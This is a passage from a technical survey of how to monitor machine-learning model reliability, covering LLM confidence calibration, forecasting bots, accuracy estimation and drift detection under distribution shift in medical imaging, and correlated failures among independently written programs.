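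*Repeated sampling* uses the randomness in how a model chooses tokens. The user asks the same question many times and takes the share of answers that agree with the first as the model's confidence. In Li and colleagues' maths tests, sampling used an average of 9,549 tokens to produce a confidence, compared with 840 when the model answered once and then stated a number, and 10 when it stated the number before answering. Unlike Monte Carlo dropout, which changes the network between passes, repeated sampling draws every answer from the same weights. A language model that has learned a wrong date can therefore repeat it a hundred times, which gives the wrong answer high confidence.

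A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right. It needs access to the model's internals and, for training, a set of answers marked right or wrong. Because the probe uses the model's representation of the question instead of its final output, it may detect information missing from the output, as Shin and Kim's distance score did for images.

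*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares all four on nine open reasoning models and five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and question set.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
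| Token probabilities, final answer | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Probe trained on marked answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |

Stated confidence did poorly even with the best of ten prompts. Agreement was by far the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its calibration was good in mathematics (ECE 0.037) but worse on the other questions (0.144), probably because calculation errors vary between attempts, while a mistaken fact comes out the same each time. The largest of the nine models has 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

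### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 better-known models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In most tests, the models reasoned first and then stated a probability for each possible answer. On average, they assigned their preferred answer a probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and when judging whether an answer was true or made up. On science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest were underconfident. The results may understate the overconfidence on the puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions for which all 11 models returned a usable response. That left 86 of the 230 puzzles, and the excluded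 ones may well have been harder.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. If S(i) is the chance of surviving to age i and q(i) the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it, a guess g with a margin of r years is right with probability

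Σ S(i) q(i), summed over i from g − r to g + r

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the correct figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the correct figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than it should have. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

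The models differed greatly in how much their confidence responded to difficulty. The researchers measured how much overconfidence rises for each point of added difficulty. A value of 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and 1 means it doesn't change with difficulty at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had the worst score, 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed between a margin of 20 years and a margin of one. The ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others.

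That is encouraging for reasoning models, but the difficulty of a LifeEval question is easy to see. Guessing a lifespan to within a year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20, whereas a question about an obscure fact can look just like one about a well-known fact. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

For a referral rule, what matters is whether referrals keep pace with errors. Let e be the model's error rate and r the share of answers the rule refers to a person. Even if every referred answer is wrong, the rule catches at most r of the errors, so its miss rate is

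m ≥ 1 − r/e

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 easy questions wrong and the rule refers 200 answers. The rule could in principle catch every error. On 1,000 harder questions, the model gets 400 wrong. If its confidence stays the same, the rule still refers 200 answers and must miss at least half of the errors, however well confidence ranks the answers. Even if the rule refers 300, it must miss at least a quarter. The hard-easy effect thus produces correlated failure, because the error rate and the lowest possible miss rate rise together.

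Overconfidence on hard questions does not always have this result. An average confidence of 34% is far too high when only 9.6% of answers are correct, but with a threshold of 80%, most of those guesses would probably still go to a person. The danger is greatest with a model like Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence stays about the same when questions get harder. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so it does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave on hard questions.

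### How training creates and corrects overconfidence

Hu and colleagues trace part of the problem to tests and training that score answers only as right or wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so it learns to guess.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) show this effect in *CALIBER*, where they trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. When they rewarded only right answers, the larger model's accuracy on new problems rose from 75% to 83%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53. On that test and three others, its ECE was within one percentage point of its error rate, as happens when a model claims near certainty every time. A rule that sent answers with stated confidence below 80% for review would have missed almost every error.

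One remedy is to reward honest confidence as well. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, the reward can be

R = c − (s − c)²

If a model is right with probability p and states confidence s, its average reward is p − p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s². This is highest at s = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right and making that chance as high as possible. With p = 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27.

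Training a model to state its confidence must also reward correct answers, because a model that refuses to answer can predict its own failure perfectly. Li and colleagues trained a model first on accuracy and then on confidence alone, and its answers became very short. When asked to find the number that makes two vectors parallel, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

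### Testing confidence on new subjects

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Training compares the first number with the share of several attempts at the same problem that succeed, and the second with whether that particular answer is right. The researchers trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested the second number on GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong). Each table cell gives the smaller model's result first.

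| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78%, 82% | 0.028, 0.022 | 0.81, 0.80 |
| GPQA | 38%, 58% | 0.093, 0.025 | 0.59, 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 63%, 57% | 0.082, 0.111 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5%, 5% | 0.296, 0.399 | 0.67, 0.67 |

Calibration and ranking failed separately. On TriviaQA, the larger model's ECE was five times as high as in mathematics, yet its confidence ranked the answers better. On GPQA, the smaller model stayed fairly well calibrated, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The mathematics figures make the models look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to keep.

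SimpleQA is the hardest test. The larger model had an accuracy of 5% and an ECE of 0.399, which means that its stated confidence averaged roughly 35% to 45%. That is much better than the near certainty of the version trained only for accuracy, whose ECE was 0.942, but it is still many times higher than the model's accuracy.

Good calibration in mathematics did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, the smaller model's ECE improved marginally in mathematics, to 0.024, but rose from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. Similarly, the calibration of Lehmann and colleagues' satellite networks on clean images was a poor guide to their calibration under cloud.

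Zollo and colleagues used a method that needs no marked answers. The model answers each of a few hundred questions twice, and they record only whether the two answers agree. A single pair is weak evidence about a question, but many pairs together can correct a confidence score. If the score is about 0.9 on 100 questions and the second answer agrees with the first on 60 of them, a new answer with that score gets a confidence of 0.6. Once the correction has been worked out, the model answers each new question only once. The more robust version of the method first trains a probe to predict agreement and then corrects the probe's output in the same way.

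They tested it across languages by fitting it to mathematics problems in some of eight languages and applying it to problems in the others. Its ECE was 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.18 for stated confidence. When they moved it between different sets of science and general-knowledge questions, its ECE was 0.16, against 0.29 for token probabilities. Between two sets of mathematics problems, its advantage nearly disappeared, at 0.095 against 0.101. Its ECE in mathematics had been 0.046 when the fitting and test data matched, so the shift roughly doubled the error.

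A simpler version, which corrected token probabilities directly, had the lowest average ECE when the test data matched the data used to fit it. When it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on the other, its ECE was 0.140, worse than that of the uncorrected probabilities. Like a temperature fitted at one hospital, the correction depended on a relationship between probability and accuracy that changed with the data.

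Agreement is also only a proxy for accuracy. At any given confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. Adding unlabelled questions shrinks the gap between confidence and agreement, but not the gap between agreement and accuracy. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is consistently wrong, the method will inherit its mistakes.

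Probes did worse in Li and colleagues' tests, which compared three methods trained on mathematics questions. The first was a probe trained on a model's activations. The second was a separate *assessor*, a small language model that predicts from the question alone whether the other model will get it right. The third was their own method, CoCA, which trains a model to state its confidence before it answers. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

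| Method | AUROC: maths, code, facts | ECE: maths, code, facts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.84, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.12, 0.71, 0.21 |
| Assessor | 0.83, 0.55, 0.61 | 0.24, 0.29, 0.26 |
| CoCA | 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 | 0.10, 0.16, 0.26 |

The probe and the assessor were the best at ranking answers in mathematics but lost most of that advantage on programming and factual questions. The model got 77% of the programming problems right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.23 of the probe's ECE of 0.71 on them. The probe must therefore have rated many correct answers as probable failures. A rule that used it to decide which answers people should check would have referred correct answers unnecessarily more often than it missed errors.

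Li and colleagues argue that predictors trained on a fixed set of graded answers tend to learn superficial patterns, such as how difficult a problem looks. The assessor had its own weights, so its failure can't come from sharing the other model's representation, but it had learned about errors only from mathematics. Their probe also judged the question before it was answered. Zollo and colleagues' probe reads the finished answer, which gives it more information and may partly explain why it transferred better.

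### Forecasts of events after training

Forecasting tournaments seem to contradict all this. The questions concern events that happen after a model's training, so it can't have memorised the answers, and the scoring punishes false confidence. On a yes-or-no question, the forecasting platform Metaculus compares two forecasters by

100 × ln(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If a bot says 99% and a person says 80%, the bot gains 21 points when the event occurs and loses 300 when it doesn't.

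In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of 50% instead of 49.9%, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 50% instead of 41%.

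Bots that regularly claimed near certainty and were wrong could not have come this close to the professionals. In spring 2026, when the gap was 1.25 points, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This pattern also suggests that the bots were not badly overconfident, because an overconfident forecaster would tend to have many small wins and a few very large losses. Still, the score combines calibration with knowledge, so a bot with better information could score as well with somewhat worse calibration.

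The tournaments are also a milder test than they seem. The events are new, but the kinds of question recur from season to season, so developers can adjust their bots to past results. The bots can also look up current news, which a model answering an obscure factual question from memory cannot do.

Some forecasts get their calibration from other people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues for parity on the institute's own benchmark, where "superforecasters" are people with outstanding forecasting records. But that benchmark shows forecasters the market price on some questions. *The copier line*, a forum post, calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored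 to market prices will follow the market when the market overreacts. Good Judgment provides superforecasters to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for monitoring because a hospital has no market price for a diagnosis. In the Metaculus tournaments, the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

It is harder to tell how much of the bots' success is due to the language models. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use the same prompt but differ in model or settings. One of them won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 only one, built on GPT-5.1, reached the top 20, and it finished outside the top ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a similar plain bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in another Metaculus contest that spring. But it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions.

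The spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel and combines the forecasts from multiple runs. Metaculus warns against treating any part of this design as the cause of its success. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which asked 39 developers about an earlier tournament, concluded that the design of the surrounding system matters much more once everyone uses a leading model. This evidence is only correlational, because the survey matched developers' answers with their bots' places on the leaderboard. Metaculus' own bots allow a direct comparison of models because they share a prompt. Even the prompt for these plain bots includes a correction, a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

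Combining bots helped too. In spring, the top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Adding weaker bots undid the gain, and a team of all 274 summer entrants trailed by 12.08 points. Metaculus could leave weaker bots out of its spring team because it chose the members by their scores on other questions whose outcomes were already known. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

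## What unlabelled data can show about a model's accuracy

A hospital that has just adopted a model may wait weeks for the true diagnoses. Until then, it has the new films, the model's output for each, and the labelled films that the developers used to validate the model. Several methods try to work out from these alone whether accuracy has fallen.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence. If that average is 0.85 on the new films, the network should be right about 85% of the time. This holds only if the network is well calibrated on the new films, and the experiments with corrupted images showed how often calibration fails.

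Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed *average thresholded confidence*, which does not need the confidences to be true probabilities. The operator picks a threshold t so that the share of validation cases with confidence below t equals the validation error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new cases below t. For example, if validation accuracy is 90%, 10% of the validation cases fall below t. If 25% of the new cases fall below t, the estimated accuracy on them is 75%.

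Some wrong answers will always have confidence above t, but the method allows for them. Suppose the network got 100 of 1,000 validation films wrong, and 60 of those errors are below t. The other 40 films below t are then correct answers, and they make up for the 40 errors above it. The estimate is right on new data if these two groups are still equal in size. In general, as shares of all cases,

true error rate − estimated error rate = (wrong answers above t) − (right answers below t)

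Suppose that 250 of 1,000 new films fall below t but the network gets 400 wrong. The estimated accuracy is 75% and the true accuracy is 60%. Even if all 250 films below t are errors, another 150 errors lie above it, so a hospital that referred every film below t would miss at least 150 of the 400 errors. The estimated error rate is the referral rate at threshold t, so both the estimate and the referral rule miss errors the network makes with high confidence.

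The method still did well in many tests. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, after temperature scaling on familiar data. In the last three rows, "new varieties" are kinds of animal or object that belong to a known class but were absent from training.

| Test data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
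| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, other years and regions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new varieties | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living objects, new varieties | 29.9 | 18.3 |

An average gap of 18 points is larger than most of the declines a hospital would want to detect.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the method works in a simple setting with one reliable feature and one misleading one. Suppose a network relies partly on signs of disease in the lungs and partly on a marking that usually accompanies disease, like the hospital markings in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. It classifies films correctly and confidently when the marking is helpful, but it is wrong when the marking is misleading and the signs in the lungs are too weak to outweigh it. If a new hospital differs only in having more films with misleading markings,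 the threshold still gives the right accuracy, because films with each kind of marking look the same as before.

The estimate can fail if the signs of disease also become weaker. Suppose their strength is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the marking has as much weight as signs of strength 2. Among films with a misleading marking, the network misclassifies those with a strength below 2, which are a fifth of the total. It is least confident near 2, so a confidence threshold that leaves a fifth of these films below it picks out strengths from 1 to 3. If strengths at the new hospital are spread evenly from 0 to only 2.5, the network misclassifies 80% of these films, but only 60% fall below the threshold. The threshold misses the errors on films with the weakest signs, where the network confidently follows the marking.

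### Why no method works for every shift

Unlabelled films show which images now occur, but not which diagnoses go with them. Suppose two ways of assigning diagnoses both fit everything the hospital knows and differ only on some of the new films. A network that agrees with the first on those films is more accurate if the first is correct than if the second is. The hospital's data are the same either way, so any method of estimating accuracy from them gives the same estimate in both cases and must be wrong in at least one, however many unlabelled films the hospital collects.

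Garg and colleagues proved that one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one probability for each label given each input. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones, and label shift is another. The hospital can estimate the new error rate under either assumption by weighting its old labelled cases, as in weighted conformal prediction. But it has to know which assumption is true, because the two can give different estimates from the same data.

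Their example uses two bell curves. Suppose a blood measurement averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At the old hospital, 10% of patients are ill. The best classifier there calls a patient ill when the measurement exceeds 2.1, and it is wrong 7.0% of the time. At a new hospital, the measurements form an equal mixture of the two curves.

One explanation is label shift, where half the new patients are ill and illness affects the measurement as before. In this case, the classifier misses 54% of the ill patients, and its error rate is 27.9%.

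The other explanation is covariate shift, in which high measurements have become more common for some unrelated reason, but a patient with any given measurement is as likely to be ill as before. About 26% of the new patients are then ill, and the error rate is 13.7%. Because the measurements are identical under both explanations, average thresholded confidence would put the error rate at 18.5% either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. A few dozen diagnoses would probably be enough to tell whether 26% or 50% of the patients are ill.

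Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The rates are equal if the old data are half healthy and half ill and the classifier's boundary lies midway between the curves. A sign error in their derivation hides this case. The impossibility result doesn't depend on this detail.

### How many labels useful prediction sets need

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, found the same gap in conformal prediction. They require prediction sets to contain the true class at least 90% of the time for each class separately, so that high coverage on common classes can't make up for failures on rare ones. Each class therefore needs its own threshold, which depends on the scores that cases of that class receive in the new data.

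Without labels, a hospital can't tell which new cases belong to a given class. Suppose the network gives some new photographs low scores for severe eye disease. They may all show mild disease, or some may be severe cases that look different at this hospital. A method that must be safe in both situations has to add "severe" to the prediction sets for these photographs, which makes the sets needlessly large if they all show mild disease.

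In their experiments, coverage for the worst class was far below the average. When they calibrated prediction sets on clip art of everyday objects and applied them to photographs, the sets contained the true class 98% of the time overall, but only 19% of the time for the worst of the 65 classes. Separate thresholds for each class, also set on clip art, raised the worst figure to 86%. When they applied a system that recognises human actions to data from a different sensor, coverage fell to about 50% overall and almost zero for the worst class, and separate thresholds made hardly any difference.

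With labels from the new data, the minimum number per class for a finite threshold is

m ≥ ln(δ / 2K) / ln(1 − α)

where K is the number of classes, α is the tolerated error rate and δ is the tolerated chance that the sets for any class fall short. The formula comes from asking when even the highest of m scores might be too low to serve as the threshold. For α = 0.1, this happens with probability 0.9^m, which must be small enough for all the classes together.

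With 60 classes and δ = 0.05, m is 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. The sets are still very large at that point. With 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as sets from ordinary calibration on the same labels, which lacks the guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. Halving the error in the thresholds takes roughly four times as many labels.

For the five grades of diabetic eye disease, the formula gives 51 labelled photographs per grade. If 5% of patients have severe disease, a clinic would need to grade 1,020 photographs on average to find 51 severe cases.

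### Twenty-nine datasets and ten methods

The impossibility result does not settle how well these methods work on shifts that occur in practice. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's ordering of the models and their order by true accuracy, where 1 means a perfect order, 0 no relation and −1 a reversed order. They called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

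The table groups the results by type of shift. The "Other" group covers satellite images from other times and regions, cell images from different laboratory batches, video frames, and photographs chosen because older networks misclassified them.

| Type of shift | Datasets | Average thresholded confidence, mean correlation (range) | Effective methods, average out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption | 4 | 0.86 (0.62 to 0.95) | 6.0 |
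| Image style | 5 | 0.83 (0.71 to 0.96) | 4.0 |
| Data collection | 8 | 0.68 (0.30 to 0.99) | 3.4 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.61 (0.37 to 0.79) | 1.7 |
| Background | 2 | 0.59 (0.22 to 0.97) | 5.0 |
| Demographics | 3 | 0.42 (0.05 to 0.81) | 1.3 |
| Other | 4 | 0.59 (−0.10 to 0.98) | 3.5 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial corruption, which earlier studies mostly used, but generally fail on natural shifts. This slightly understates how well average thresholded confidence did, since it was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets.

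The two medical datasets were among the hardest. On Camelyon17, which contains lymph-node slides from different hospitals, average thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.30, and a method that tracks the change in average confidence from old to new data had one of −0.51. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, the two methods had correlations of 0.05 and −0.75. A hospital that used the second method there to pick the model with the highest estimated accuracy would probably get one of the least accurate. The only effective method on CheXpert, with a correlation of 0.78, measures how far apart the network's predicted classes lie in its internal representation.

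The CheXpert test set consisted only of women who were ill, a group the researchers chose because models tend to do badly on it. This helps to explain the reversed ranking, since a model that confidently calls most of these patients healthy has high confidence but low accuracy. Yu and colleagues suspect that associations between a patient's group and the diagnosis caused the reversal. When they tested groups of images without such misleading associations, average thresholded confidence had correlations of 0.74 to 0.88.

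One of the methods slightly alters each picture and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Its rankings of ImageNet models became less reliable as the corruption grew more severe and the models made more errors.

A hospital usually wants to track a single model over time, and rank correlations between models are of little use for this. A method could rank 90 models perfectly while overestimating the accuracy of each by 20 percentage points. Garg and colleagues measured the error in the accuracy estimate itself, which is more relevant to the hospital, but they tested fewer kinds of shift.

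### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Another approach compares the inputs directly and ignores the model's confidence. A *two-sample test* checks whether two collections of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of each collection that falls below a given value, and finds the largest gap between those shares across all values. If 30% of old films and 45% of new ones have a brightness below some value, the gap there is 0.15. With 500 films in each collection, any gap above about 0.09 is significant at the 5% level. With 100 in each, the threshold is about 0.19, so a gap of 0.15 would not be significant.

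An image contains too many numbers to test one by one. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore reduced each image to a short list of numbers before testing. They compared several ways of doing so on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, under shifts that included noise, adversarial alterations and missing classes. Testing the outputs of a trained classifier worked best overall. This test again depends partly on the model, because it can't detect a change in the images that leaves the classifier's outputs the same.

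They also tried a *domain classifier*, a network that learns to tell old images from new ones. They trained it on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. If the collections come from the same distribution, it should do no better than chance. With 200 held-out images, half of them new, random guessing gets 113 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high indicates a shift.

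A domain classifier can also show what has changed, since the images it most confidently classifies as new are typical of the shift. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label those images and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. If accuracy is low, the shift is probably harmful. This takes few labels, but it measures accuracy on the most unusual images, not on the new data as a whole.

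### X-rays during the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They used a network to check each X-ray for 14 findings. For the drift test, they combined its outputs with an autoencoder's summary of the image.

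The test detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the network's AUROC stayed about the same. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to detect drift. For a hospital looking for errors, the same result means that a correct drift alarm can go off even when the model ranks patients as well as before.

The alarm could still have been useful. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the network had no output for it, and the AUROC could not reveal that gap. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and drift can make such labels less accurate.

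An input test can also show that a labelled audit is out of date. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of men and 25% of women, and a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients used to be men. The audit gives an error rate of 7%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true rate is 23%, but the audit still gives 7%. Kore and colleagues give a similar example, in which a drift alarm would prompt staff to change whom they sample.

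The tests needed many images to detect ordinary changes. When the researchers gradually raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a significant result, even at an increase of 50%. With 4,000 images, which a small hospital might take months to collect, the test detected an increase of 40%. With 4,000 images, it also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase for patients over 65.

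*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that updating a model after drift alarms helped in the Toronto hospitals it studied, but there is little experience outside research. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several drift monitors for medical images but only a few reports of such systems in routine use.

### Alarms about changes that do no harm

A network can ignore a change that a drift test detects. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, showed this with an exact experiment on two public chest X-ray networks. Each represents a film by 1,024 numbers and computes its outputs from them with a linear layer. If W is the matrix of that layer's weights and h the representation, adding any change d with Wd = 0 leaves the outputs the same:

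W(h + d) = Wh

Such changes can occur in 1,013 of the 1,024 dimensions. Badea and colleagues made six of them, some small and some large. A two-sample test on the representation detected all six, while a test on the outputs detected none, and the networks' errors stayed the same. Shin and Kim used similar hidden changes to find errors, but Badea and colleagues designed theirs to be harmless.

The researchers then altered the films in 30 ordinary ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The test on the representation raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the test on the outputs did so in 52%. To find out which signals reflected harm, the researchers used 27 of the alterations to learn how each signal related to the rise in the Brier score, then predicted the rise for the remaining three on the other network. They repeated this for every group of three.

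The average change in the predicted probabilities gave the best predictions, with an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always predicting the average rise. The signals from the representation did no better than always predicting the average. When Badea and colleagues measured harm by the AUROC instead, a signal from the representation gave the best predictions, and the change in probabilities did worse than predicting the average. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before it chooses a monitor.

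The two networks had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75. However, two better networks gave the same result in the exact experiment. Learning how a signal relates to harm also requires labelled films from earlier shifts, and blurred copies of old films may not resemble films from a new hospital.

A shift that affects the model can have more than one cause. Suppose blood lactate results go missing from many records. Doctors may be ordering the test less often because their patients are healthier, or a software fault may be losing the results. The records look the same in both cases, but a repair would restore the model's accuracy only if the cause is the software fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes recreating both kinds of change on old labelled data to estimate the model's current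 performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. Knowing how the data pipeline works therefore provides some of the information that the inputs lack.

### Testing only for harmful shift

Some recent tests are meant to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors, so the test can only be as good as those estimates. When Badea and colleagues tried a version on their X-ray networks, the estimates explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between films.

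*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes another test, Detectron, which trains a *critic* to contradict the deployed model on the new inputs. It raises an alarm if the critic contradicts the model significantly more often than it would on familiar data. On familiar inputs, the labelled examples constrain the answer tightly, so the critic can seldom give a different one. The model's answers are less trustworthy on inputs where the labelled examples constrain the answer less.

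Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted this idea to tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a labelled table and some new rows, these networks predict the missing labels without further training. Training a separate critic of this kind would take too much computation, so the researchers' method, CALD, briefly retrains only the network's last layers.

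The retraining has two goals. The network should predict the true labels of some familiar cases, the *anchor*, and it should contradict its own earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the anchor, these goals conflict and the error on the anchor stays high. If the new cases are different enough, the network can pursue both, and the anchor error falls. For a small step of size η, the change in the anchor error is approximately

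−η |g(a)|² − η g(a)·g(e)

where g(a) and g(e) are the gradients of the two goals. When the goals conflict, the gradients point in opposing directions, g(a)·g(e) is negative, and the second term cancels part of the improvement.

To set the alarm, the user runs the procedure on 50 batches of familiar data and records the anchor error for each. The alarm goes off if the error for a new batch is among the lowest 5%. If the user fixes all the settings in advance, the probability of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%.

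Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on two such networks, TabPFN and TabICL, under 14 shifts. They counted the seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points as harmful. The table shows the average alarm rate for each group. A good monitor has a high rate in the first column and a low one in the second.

| Monitor | Alarms, harmful shifts | Alarms, harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
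| CALD, TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD, TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Plain confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Two-sample test | 94% | 83% |
| Distance from training data (relative) | 65% | 39% |

The two-sample test caught harmful shifts mainly because it nearly always raised an alarm. CALD with TabICL was better, but it improved only modestly on plain confidence. It raised as many alarms on harmful shifts and 12 points fewer on harmless ones. Much of that difference came from census data on which accuracy rose by 9.4 points, where plain confidence always raised an alarm and CALD never did. The researchers also used known shifted data to choose one setting for each dataset. A hospital would not have such data, but the researchers report similar average results with a fixed setting.

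Some of CALD's false alarms are debatable. On bank-customer data, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. These alarms count as false because the drop was just below the cut-off, but many operators would want to know about a drop of that size.

Other false alarms are unavoidable for any monitor that uses only the distribution of the inputs. Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients under 65, 95% of those between 65 and 80, and 60% of those over 80. Replacing patients in their fifties with patients in their seventies changes the inputs a great deal but leaves accuracy the same, while replacing them with patients in their eighties lowers accuracy. Distinguishing these two shifts requires knowing where the model makes its mistakes. CALD also does not cover pure label shift, concept shift, hostile inputs or faults in the software that supplies the data.

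## Using other models as a check

Most of the monitors described so far use evidence from the model they monitor. A hospital could instead run a second model on the same films and compare the answers. If the answers for a film differ, at least one is wrong, and a doctor can review the film. The comparison misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer, so a second model is less useful as a check the more often the two make the same mistakes.

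### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than chance if some inputs are harder than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a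 28th, thoroughly tested program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If version i fails with probability p(i) and failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same test is

1 − P₀ − P₀ Σ p(i) / (1 − p(i))

where P₀ is the probability that none fails. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 such tests in a million. There were 1,255, ten times as many, and on two of them eight versions failed together.

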